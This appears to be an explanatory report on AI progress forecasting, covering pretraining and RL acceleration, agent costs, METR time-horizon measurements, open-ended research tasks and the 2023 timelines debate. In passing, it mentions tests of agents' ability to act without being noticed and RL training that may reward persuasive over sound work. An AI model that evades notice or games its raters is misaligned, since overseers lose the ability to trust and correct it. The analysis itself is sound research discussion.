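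If gw is right, the average over the whole period, about 0.05 a year, is a better guide than the steep part. It is twice the old rate but only a third of the new one. Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster, but the speedup was smaller, about 2.4 times. Its loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months to February 2025 and by 0.025 in the seven months to November 2026, including unreleased models. The two companies test on different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic's smaller speedup suggests that OpenAI's factor of seven overstates how much pretraining has sped up across the industry.

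Part of the acceleration could also be measurement error. OpenAI used a small sample of code, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

Progress on general capability scores didn't speed up as much as progress on loss. To explain the gap, METR's researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could get much better at predicting text without gaining as much from long reasoning.

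Models can also improve without lower pretraining loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. About half of the progress in these models therefore came from something other than lower pretraining loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

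### Was reinforcement learning a temporary boost?

Progress sped up when companies began to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

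Some forecasters expected this to end in 2026 or 2027, because companies could increase RL quickly only while it was a small part of their compute. Suppose a company uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for RL. Ten times as much RL raises the total by only 9%, from 100 to 109. Another tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099, more than five times the previous total. According to a comment on tdo's page, xAI had used similar amounts of compute for pretraining and RL on its Grok 4 model by mid-2025. Once RL used as much compute as pretraining, the forecasters reasoned, it could grow only as fast as total compute, and time horizons would return to doubling about every seven months.

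RL also gets less information than pretraining from the same amount of compute. Pretraining corrects the model on every token, whereas an agent that writes 200,000 tokens while repairing a program may receive only one result, pass or fail. Longer tasks make this worse, since each attempt takes more compute and still produces one result. Ord has argued that this makes RL an inefficient use of compute.

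The predicted slowdown had not happened by November 2026. METR's latest doubling time was 3.6 months, and Kinniment and colleagues described the capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly". The prediction for 2026 was therefore wrong, at least for METR's tasks. It is too early to judge the prediction for 2027.

The argument about RL's share of compute may still be sound. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again in early 2026, which could have hidden a slowdown in the gains from RL. In November 2026, nostalgebraist noted that companies had accelerated at different times, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments. OpenAI's rate of progress on the capability index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both may be the same one-time change, the arrival of large-scale RL. In that case,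 the industry's progress looked continuous partly because Anthropic sped up a year after OpenAI.

### The cost of long runs

Some of the recent gains also add a cost to every task. Ord has argued that progress came mainly from more test-time compute, and that the costs of this compute rise steeply. A company can spread the one-time cost of a training run over millions of users, but an agent that reasons ten times as long needs about ten times as much computation for reasoning on each task.

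The computation an agent needs can grow faster than the length of its run. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record and the model processes the whole record before the next step. It would process about 10 million tokens over 100 steps and about 40 million over 200. Providers reduce this computation by storing the results of earlier processing. Agents can also replace old records with short summaries, but they risk losing something they need later.

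A time horizon doesn't include these costs. *Expenditure horizon* (2026) proposes measuring the budget at which hiring people becomes more cost-effective than running agents. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Suppose an agent finds improvements worth 4% for $2,000 but needs $15,000 to reach 6%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would also reach 6% for $15,000, so the agent's expenditure horizon would be $15,000. The agent is the better choice below that budget, even if it could never match what people achieve with more money.

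Companies already spend heavily on agents. dprkay cites OpenAI data in which one in ten researchers used at least $7,500 worth of AI a day by August 2026, about twice the level five weeks earlier. Even if OpenAI's real costs are a tenth of that, dprkay expects only a few more doublings before the spending becomes unsustainable.

### What if compute grows more slowly?

Compute contributes to progress in two ways. It trains models directly, and it pays for the experiments that researchers use to find better methods. Whitfill and colleagues combine both in one formula, in which all growth rates are logarithmic:

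growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute)

γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. λ measures how much extra experiments speed up the discovery of better methods, and β how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If λ/β is 1 and both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, half the growth in time horizons comes from larger training runs and half from better methods. But compute paid for both halves. This is how Kaplan can say that algorithms have dominated progress while calling compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

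It is even harder to separate the effects of compute and methods if some methods work only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A company that tested the design only on small models would hardly notice the benefit. One that moved to the larger scale would gain almost fourfold in efficiency on top of the extra compute, and could credit that gain to either the design or the scale.

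According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that a handful of scale-dependent methods account for the vast majority of apparent efficiency gains in pretraining. If so, a limit on the size of training runs would also remove much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress.

Whitfill and colleagues used their formula to predict progress if OpenAI's compute followed the company's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. Epoch AI, by contrast, expects the growth in training compute to continue through 2030.

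The delay also depends on how fast horizons are growing before compute slows. Suppose the best horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, about 5.6 doublings away. Suppose also that in January 2028 the growth of compute slows from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold, which is half the rate on a log scale. Under the formula, horizons then take twice as long to double.

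| Doubling time before the slowdown | Target reached if compute growth continues | Target reached after the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2028 | January 2029 | 6 months |
| 7 months | Early 2030 | April 2032 | About 2 years |

On the faster trend, almost four of the doublings occur before compute growth slows, so a forecaster who expects that trend to last has much less reason to worry about chip supplies or investment in 2028.

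Results since 2025 cast doubt on the formula's central assumption that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Whitfill and colleagues inferred this from the steady growth of both. But if horizons had kept doubling every seven months, they would have risen from GPT-5's 3.6 hours in August 2025 to about 16 hours by November 2026, while METR's results point to about 40. Epoch AI's figures show no matching acceleration in training compute.

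The formula also treats experimental compute as the only input to better methods, so it leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research by doing more of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence about this assumption. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) explains that progress at Anthropic became about twice as fast while its training compute grew no faster than before. He takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra research work barely helps unless compute also grows faster. It doesn't rule out his own more moderate view, that a shortage of compute would limit progress to several times its current speed.

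Faster growth in experimental compute could also explain some of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

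## Does success on well-specified tasks carry over to open-ended work?

Success carries over partly, but AI agents are still much weaker at work whose success is hard to define or slow to appear. In 2026 they completed well-specified software projects that would take a person weeks. Yet when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Agents at OpenAI also fail at much shorter tasks than one would expect from METR's time horizons, although part of that gap may come from different ways of counting human time.

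### Why quick, automatic scoring matters

Repairing a program until it passes a set of tests is a well-specified task because the tests define success. If the tests take a minute to run, one computer can score 1,440 attempts a day. Finding a promising direction for AI research is open-ended. People may disagree about what "promising" means, results may take six months, and a failure may be due to a poor direction, flawed experiments or bad luck.

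This matters for training because RL depends on scores. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solutions, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A training algorithm that received only two results a year would have almost nothing to learn from. A company can ask people or another model to rate open-ended work, but training would favour whatever impresses the raters, and a persuasive report may impress them more than a sound one.

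Mistakes also come to light sooner in a field with clear standards, whereas a bad choice of research direction could go unnoticed for months. For example, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

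Skills that a model learns on checkable tasks may still help with open-ended work. An agent that has learned to test its guesses while debugging might do the same when it investigates why a product is losing customers. A METR study of nine benchmarks, in areas such as scientific reasoning, robotics and self-driving, found similar exponential trends outside software, though with very different time horizons. Because benchmarks have clear measures of success, the result shows that progress extends to other subjects, but not that it extends to work without such measures.

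### METR's tests of judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

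A good evaluation has to measure something worth knowing, resist cheating and be affordable to run. Researchers at METR weigh these criteria daily, so they are well placed to judge the designs. But a result of zero doesn't show how close the designs came to being useful, since designs that each needed one more revision would get the same result as hopeless ones. The result would also be easier to interpret alongside the share of human designs that the same judges find useful.

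The philosophy test has a human baseline, but people disagree about what makes a philosophical argument good, so a model could score badly partly because it applies different standards. The test is still informative because assessing an argument is a short task. An agent that can do programming work that would take a person days may judge a few pages of reasoning poorly, so a long time horizon doesn't guarantee good judgement.

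Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would require much more work.

### How METR's other tasks differ from a job

METR's original paper listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, which Nathan Witkin quotes in Transformer's critique of the METR graph:

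- A computer scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be.
- The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently.
- Very few punish a single mistake.
- The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

The billing project differs from METR's tasks in all five ways. Someone has to agree with the finance department on what counts as an unchanged invoice. Other engineers are working on the same code, the old database can handle only a limited amount of extra copying during business hours, and a wrong deletion could be permanent. New bills also keep arriving while the agent copies the old ones.

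METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to score every task that takes a person at least a minute. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin argues that METR should have treated this as its main result, because the messier tasks are the most like real work.

The 30% figure dates from March 2025, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now. METR also found that models were improving at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of its tasks, which suggests messiness delays success rather than preventing it. But even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, so they were still much tidier than choosing a research direction.

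Automatic scoring can overstate success. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A program can pass every test and still duplicate the company's existing code or be hard to maintain. In another METR study, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems.

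Models may also have already seen some of the solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of related tasks that METR took from its main collection. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Memorising part of a solution could help a model on these tasks, but not with a company's private code.

### Does an unfamiliar codebase distort the trend?

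METR found that its own engineers solved problems from its software 5 to 18 times as fast as its recruits, who were new to the code. A task recorded as taking five hours might therefore take someone who knows the code an hour or less. Witkin concludes that METR's human times, and the time horizons based on them, are too long.

Readers replied that such an error leaves the pace of progress unchanged if it affects all tasks equally. Witkin answered that the error may be larger for long tasks, where expertise can save more time. Suppose people who know the code are twice as fast as METR's recruits on a 10-minute task and ten times as fast on a 10-hour one. Measured by their times, a rise in the time horizon from 10 minutes to 10 hours (5.9 doublings) would be a rise from 5 minutes to 1 hour (3.6 doublings). A doubling time of seven months would become about eleven and a half.

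ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's strongest recruits attempted its hardest tasks. If they did, the resulting bias would distort the doubling time in the opposite direction, so the exact rate of growth remains uncertain.

### What happens when OpenAI's researchers delegate work?

Records of real work avoid many of these problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* described how the company's research staff use coding agents, and a second *Research acceleration* report followed on 18 November. The table shows the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

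| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The distinction between checkable and open-ended work doesn't explain this gap, because a computer can test whether serving code runs and how fast it is. The code may be harder to write, or the tasks may be longer.

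OpenAI did not time people doing these tasks. In its September report, it used an AI agent to classify past work sessions, grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November report did the same, its success rate could be very different from the rate for all tasks. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, 50 have a clear outcome, and 23 of those succeed. The reported success rate is 46%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 23% to 73%, depending on how many of the other 50 succeeded. The tasks with unclear outcomes probably include much of the open-ended work.

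Another problem is that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed, as The Rundown AI notes, so the rise could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are routine, it succeeds at 23% overall. If staff learn to delegate mostly routine tasks, so that these make up 72%, the success rate doubles to 46% even though the agent hasn't improved.

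The bias can also go the other way, because people give better agents harder work. OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a four-hour task in October may still be less routine than a four-hour task in March. Nobody can tell which bias is larger unless old and new agents attempt the same set of tasks.

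The unaided success rate also understates how useful an agent is to someone who checks on it. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, and the two reports counted tasks the same way, agents completed more than 70% of four-to-eight-hour tasks with or without help. This may explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

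The most open-ended part of research hardly appears in these figures. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. In interviews for the November report, staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

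### A gap of 33 times

Naam argues that these records discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He compares the 80% time horizon implied by benchmark scores with the one he derives from each company's internal data. Google's data come from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. For matched models, the benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The forecasts in the original AI 2027 scenario are 111 and 114 times those internal figures, respectively.

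His larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, use the reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of any company on 1 September. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If the middle of each time band is taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's logistic formula gives these results:

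| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on delegated tasks | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon on delegated tasks | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, and the check shows the same slow growth from March. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, with a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's 3.6 months. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they are well below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data.

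Using 80% also makes the gap look larger. In METR's November tests, the best agents had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. That is 18 times the 2.2 hours in OpenAI's data, rather than 133 times.

### Can the objections explain the gap?

Naam's post lists three objections. The first is that his benchmark figures are converted from scores on Epoch AI's capability index, so small errors in the score become large errors in hours. In the similar formula that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2025, a score that is 0.3 too high triples the time horizon. But a ratio of 33 would require a score 0.95 too high, which is more than the difference between GPT-4o and o3. METR's direct tests also found long horizons, so the conversion can't be the main explanation.

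A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. If its models set the 26.7-hour record, comparing that record with work at OpenAI and Google is unfair. This explains why Naam's ratios fall from 133 to 33 and from 177 to 41 when he matches the models, but not why a gap remains. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check how its agents do on similar work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, but that figure counts tasks that Claude mostly completed from a broad prompt under human supervision.

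The third objection is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. An agent may lack permission to use a system it needs, or a researcher may ask for a speed-up that no program could achieve. People have completed most of METR's tasks, so this problem is rarer among them. Impossible tasks have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If a fifth of all tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds on only 80% of them, and an ordinary agent has no 80% horizon.

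The next table shows how the formula fits OpenAI's October tasks if we assume that a certain share was impossible in both time bands and remove that share.

| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

Even if 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would rise less than fivefold. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a substantial part of the gap, but not for a factor of 33.

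Familiarity with the code could explain more of the gap. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the company's software, they would be much shorter than METR's for the same task. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as its recruits. At those speeds, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take someone familiar with the code between 2.2 and 8 hours. The 50% horizon in OpenAI's data is 2.2 hours, at the bottom of that range. The comparison is rough because METR measured the difference on problems from a single codebase, but it suggests that much of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length.

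This explanation supports Naam's most important point for employers, that a one-week horizon on METR's chart does not mean an agent can do a week of an experienced employee's work. It gives less support to his claim that the charts are badly wrong about growth, because OpenAI's 50% horizon also rose quickly. The selection bias he describes also remains, because benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can score and so leave out much of the messy work of a real job.

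### Projects that last for weeks

Agents have completed some very long projects when success was easy to check. Cotra describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run), and ported a giant game. Each would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected and than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

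A C compiler is an unusually convenient project for an agent. A published standard defines the language, so the agent doesn't have to decide what the customer wants. Programmers have written huge numbers of test programs, and the agent can compare its compiler's output with that of existing compilers. Each failed test shows the agent what to work on next, and if it loses track of its progress, it can run the tests again.

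METR (2026) found the same contrast when it reviewed how AI companies were using agents in February and March. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding existing software, finding security flaws or making programs faster. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, at acting without being noticed and at predicting what an opponent would do.

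Stronger models still have this weakness. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its June release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had solved before. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

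### Are these failures of executive function?

Only some of the failures count as failures of long-horizon planning. The clearest case is Mythos 5's performance on the open-ended research task, because deciding which information deserves attention and how to measure progress is part of keeping work directed at a goal. Even here, the model may have organised its work well but lacked the experience to know which measure mattered, which would be a failure of research taste rather than planning.

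The misread instructions are harder to classify, because the model may have understood them and later forgotten them, which is a memory problem, or never understood them, which is a comprehension problem. METR's description, that the model failed "to correctly interpret" the instructions, fits a comprehension problem better. The low scores on philosophical arguments can't usefully be called executive failures, because the task gives a model little opportunity to lose track and little need to change course. Predicting an opponent's behaviour depends mainly on understanding other agents.

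OpenAI's interventions could be the best evidence on this question if the company recorded why each one was necessary. If an engineer had to remind the agent on the billing project that the invoices must stay the same, that would suggest the agent had forgotten the requirement or lost track of its goal. If the engineer had to ask it to run the comparison before reporting success, that would suggest it hadn't checked its work. But if the engineer told it that the finance department also needs last year's credit notes, the agent may have done nothing wrong, since it had no way of knowing. A count of interventions would include all three without distinguishing them, although better memory would prevent only the first.

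## Why do some forecasters expect continued scaling to be enough?

Short-timeline forecasters make four main arguments. They expect skills from short tasks to carry over to long ones, and they expect teams of agents to divide projects that are too long for one agent. They point out that AI overcame earlier barriers without a new kind of system. They also argue that AI doesn't have to plan well to speed up the research that would remove its remaining weaknesses.

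The argument about research now has the most direct evidence. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause. But Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up a month earlier.

### The 2023 dialogue

*AI Timelines* is a November 2023 debate about when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median estimate of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40.

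Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from models that estimate how much compute such an AI needs and when companies will have it. Erdil gave models of this kind a 50% chance of capturing most of what matters. He said he would roughly agree with Cotra if he fully accepted them. Much of the gap between her estimate of 13 years and his of 40 therefore came from his suspicion that the models were missing something important that nobody could identify.

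### Do short tasks teach the skills for long ones?

A month-long project consists largely of shorter tasks, such as reading code, running a test and deciding what to do next. A model that has learned to do these well may need only greater reliability and a little practice at long projects. Kokotajlo held this view in the dialogue.

The opposing view was that a model needs much more compute to learn a task when feedback on each attempt takes longer to arrive. Balancing a broom gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company gives it over months or years. In her earlier forecasts, Cotra had put most of the weight on training with medium or long tasks.

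Kokotajlo guessed that a model could learn from 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, plus 100 million or fewer tasks that each last a million seconds (about 12 days). If a moment is one second, the short examples contain 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, and the long tasks at most double that. Using 12-day tasks for all 100 trillion examples would take a million times as much experience as the short examples. A small disagreement about how much learning transfers from short tasks to long ones can therefore lead to enormously different estimates of the compute needed.

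By 2023, Cotra agreed that the most likely route was language models trained on short tasks, plus a lot of engineering. She still had doubts about how well these models would learn unfamiliar skills. Human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah and can also run companies, but she saw no comparable transfer in language models and leaned against expecting it soon. She thought companies could still automate AI research by training models directly on that work. Weak transfer would leave many small gaps, which would take more scale or engineering to fill.

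Erdil expected the gaps to last longer. He thought even the systems of 2033 might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complex programs, or have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. He and Cotra said they would shorten their timelines if an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at a completely new kind after about an hour. Kokotajlo didn't think his forecast depended on this ability.

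METR's results since then are consistent with skills transferring to longer software tasks, though companies don't publish how many long tasks they use in training. The strongest objection is that skills may not transfer to a different kind of work. Models can finish week-long software tasks, yet METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

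If long tasks need few new skills, time horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially. A person who can manage a one-year project doesn't have to learn much to manage a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier than earlier ones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that forecasters strongly disagree about how much to expect this.

### Can a team of agents divide the work?

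Kokotajlo also argued in the 2023 dialogue that agents only need to notice and recover from enough of their errors for a "massive parallel society of LLM agents" to make progress. A company could then complete a one-year project even if no single agent had a one-year time horizon.

This requires someone to split the project into parts that agents can do separately, and to recognise which parts have failed. That is possible when the project resembles a thousand one-hour problems, which METR does not count as a 1,000-hour task. Many agents could work on such problems at once, or search different parts of a 10-million-word text, so a one-hour horizon is already enough. They can't share a debugging job in which each repair exposes the next problem, because nobody can assign the second problem until the first repair is done.

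Suppose a 2,000-hour project divides neatly into 50 parts of 40 hours, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each part. The chance that all 50 succeed at the first attempt is about one in a quadrillion. If a reliable check catches every failure and each new attempt has an independent 50% chance, the agent needs about 100 attempts on average to finish the project. But Nguyen and Fithian found that models tend to succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. In the extreme case, the agent would complete 25 parts and fail at the other 25 however many times it tried.

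In the billing project, ten agents could rewrite ten programs at the same time, but someone would first have to find all the programs and choose one rounding rule. If one agent then discovered an eleventh program that writes to the old database, someone would have to work out which other agents needed to change their work. Dividing the project shortens each agent's task, but whoever coordinates the agents still needs to understand the whole project. The argument is strongest for projects with clear boundaries and good tests, such as the C compiler that agents have already written.

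### Did earlier barriers really give way?

One commenter on *AI Timelines* made the testable claim that language models lacked long-term memory and a way to work by exploring and revising. The commenter therefore doubted that AI could handle even a software project that takes a skilled person one week. Developers already had workarounds, such as retrieving stored notes and having models write out their reasoning, but the commenter expected these to be too rigid for real projects.

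Kokotajlo replied that the workarounds might be good enough after a few years of experimentation. He said that if four years passed without significant progress, he would admit he was totally wrong about something.

Three years later, the best agents in METR's tests could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a working week. These agents are still language models that use tools, notes and written reasoning. They overcame the barrier on this kind of work much as Kokotajlo had expected.

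It is harder to say that scale alone overcame this obstacle. Most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reinforcement learning and written reasoning, so anyone who said in 2023 that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough could claim to have been right. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company's model, Agent-1, trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as much compute as GPT-4. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a fortieth of that amount.

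Scaling up RL also did not lengthen time horizons as quickly as some had argued it could. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that much more RL could bring an eight-hour time horizon by August of that year. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

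A list of fallen barriers also leaves out those that lasted longer than expected. In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, Cotra wrote that she had expected agents to book flights, reserve restaurants and shop for her before they could do hour-long programming tasks, but the programming came first. Another commenter, apparently Erdil, wrote that long-context coherence, agency and executive function were improving only about as fast as expected, despite faster progress in reasoning. The best time horizon was then about 40 minutes, and it has since grown about 60-fold.

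Even if the next barrier is also overcome, past progress isn't enough to determine how long that will take. Erdil thought forecasters should multiply their estimates to allow for unexpected problems, while Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that nobody would halve the slope of a long-running trend to allow for such delays. His argument works for time horizons, which have a measured trend, but it is less useful for research judgement, which has no measured trend.

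### Does AI have to plan well to speed up research?

Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed a possible bet that shows how AI could speed up research without planning the research itself. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He wanted to know when AI could replace the engineers he would need, while he still designed the experiments and interpreted the results. He thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15.

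In this argument, agents can speed up AI research without having good research taste. If they do the engineering, people can test more ideas, and some of those ideas will make the next agents better. Davidson describes the feedback loop in three steps: more capable models supply more research labour, the extra labour increases the total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable models. On this view, poor planning and the lack of continual learning are problems that faster research can solve.

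In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario that reached superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. Each participant then estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to a given stage.

| Latest stage reached | Erdil | Cotra | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (November 2023) | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| A larger model than GPT-4, with some new abilities | 6% | 28% | 50% |
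| A popular general-purpose agent | 12% | 37% | 65% |
| A still larger model that plays some new games decently | 15% | 50% | 70% |
| Agents that keep learning from customers' tasks and roughly double researchers' productivity | 30% | 75% | 90% |
| AI that does nearly all its company's machine-learning research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo and Cotra would have been fairly confident of AGI once AI doubled researchers' productivity. Erdil would still have thought it unlikely at that stage, and his estimate jumped only when AI did nearly all the research. He explained that he had assumed the AI could also run the whole company, and that his estimate would have been lower if it could do only the research.

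Erdil's caution makes sense if the work that AI can't do limits the rest. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a case in which coding takes half of researchers' time and other work takes the other half. If every project needs both in fixed proportions, faster coding can never more than double the output. More generally, if people must still do a share h of the original work at the old speed, and AI makes the rest s times as fast, then:

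overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If planning takes half of researchers' time and AI makes only the rest of their work 10 times as fast, research goes 1.8 times as fast. If planning takes a tenth of their time, research goes 5.3 times as fast, and it can't go more than 10 times as fast however much AI speeds up the rest. Poor planning by AI is therefore a serious obstacle if planning takes half of researchers' time, but a minor one if it takes a twentieth. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because a researcher who can easily test 20 ideas has less need to choose the best one in advance.

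Slow feedback from the outside world is another possible limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra describes co-author Arvind Narayanan's argument that developers of products such as self-driving cars must wait to collect data from real use, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. AI research is less exposed to this problem because most of its experiments run on computers. Kokotajlo also argued in 2023 that AI companies would use automated engineers themselves long before the wider economy did.

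### Has AI already sped up research at Anthropic?

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

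The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration could be measurement error.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives a factor of about 1.7 from METR's estimates, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

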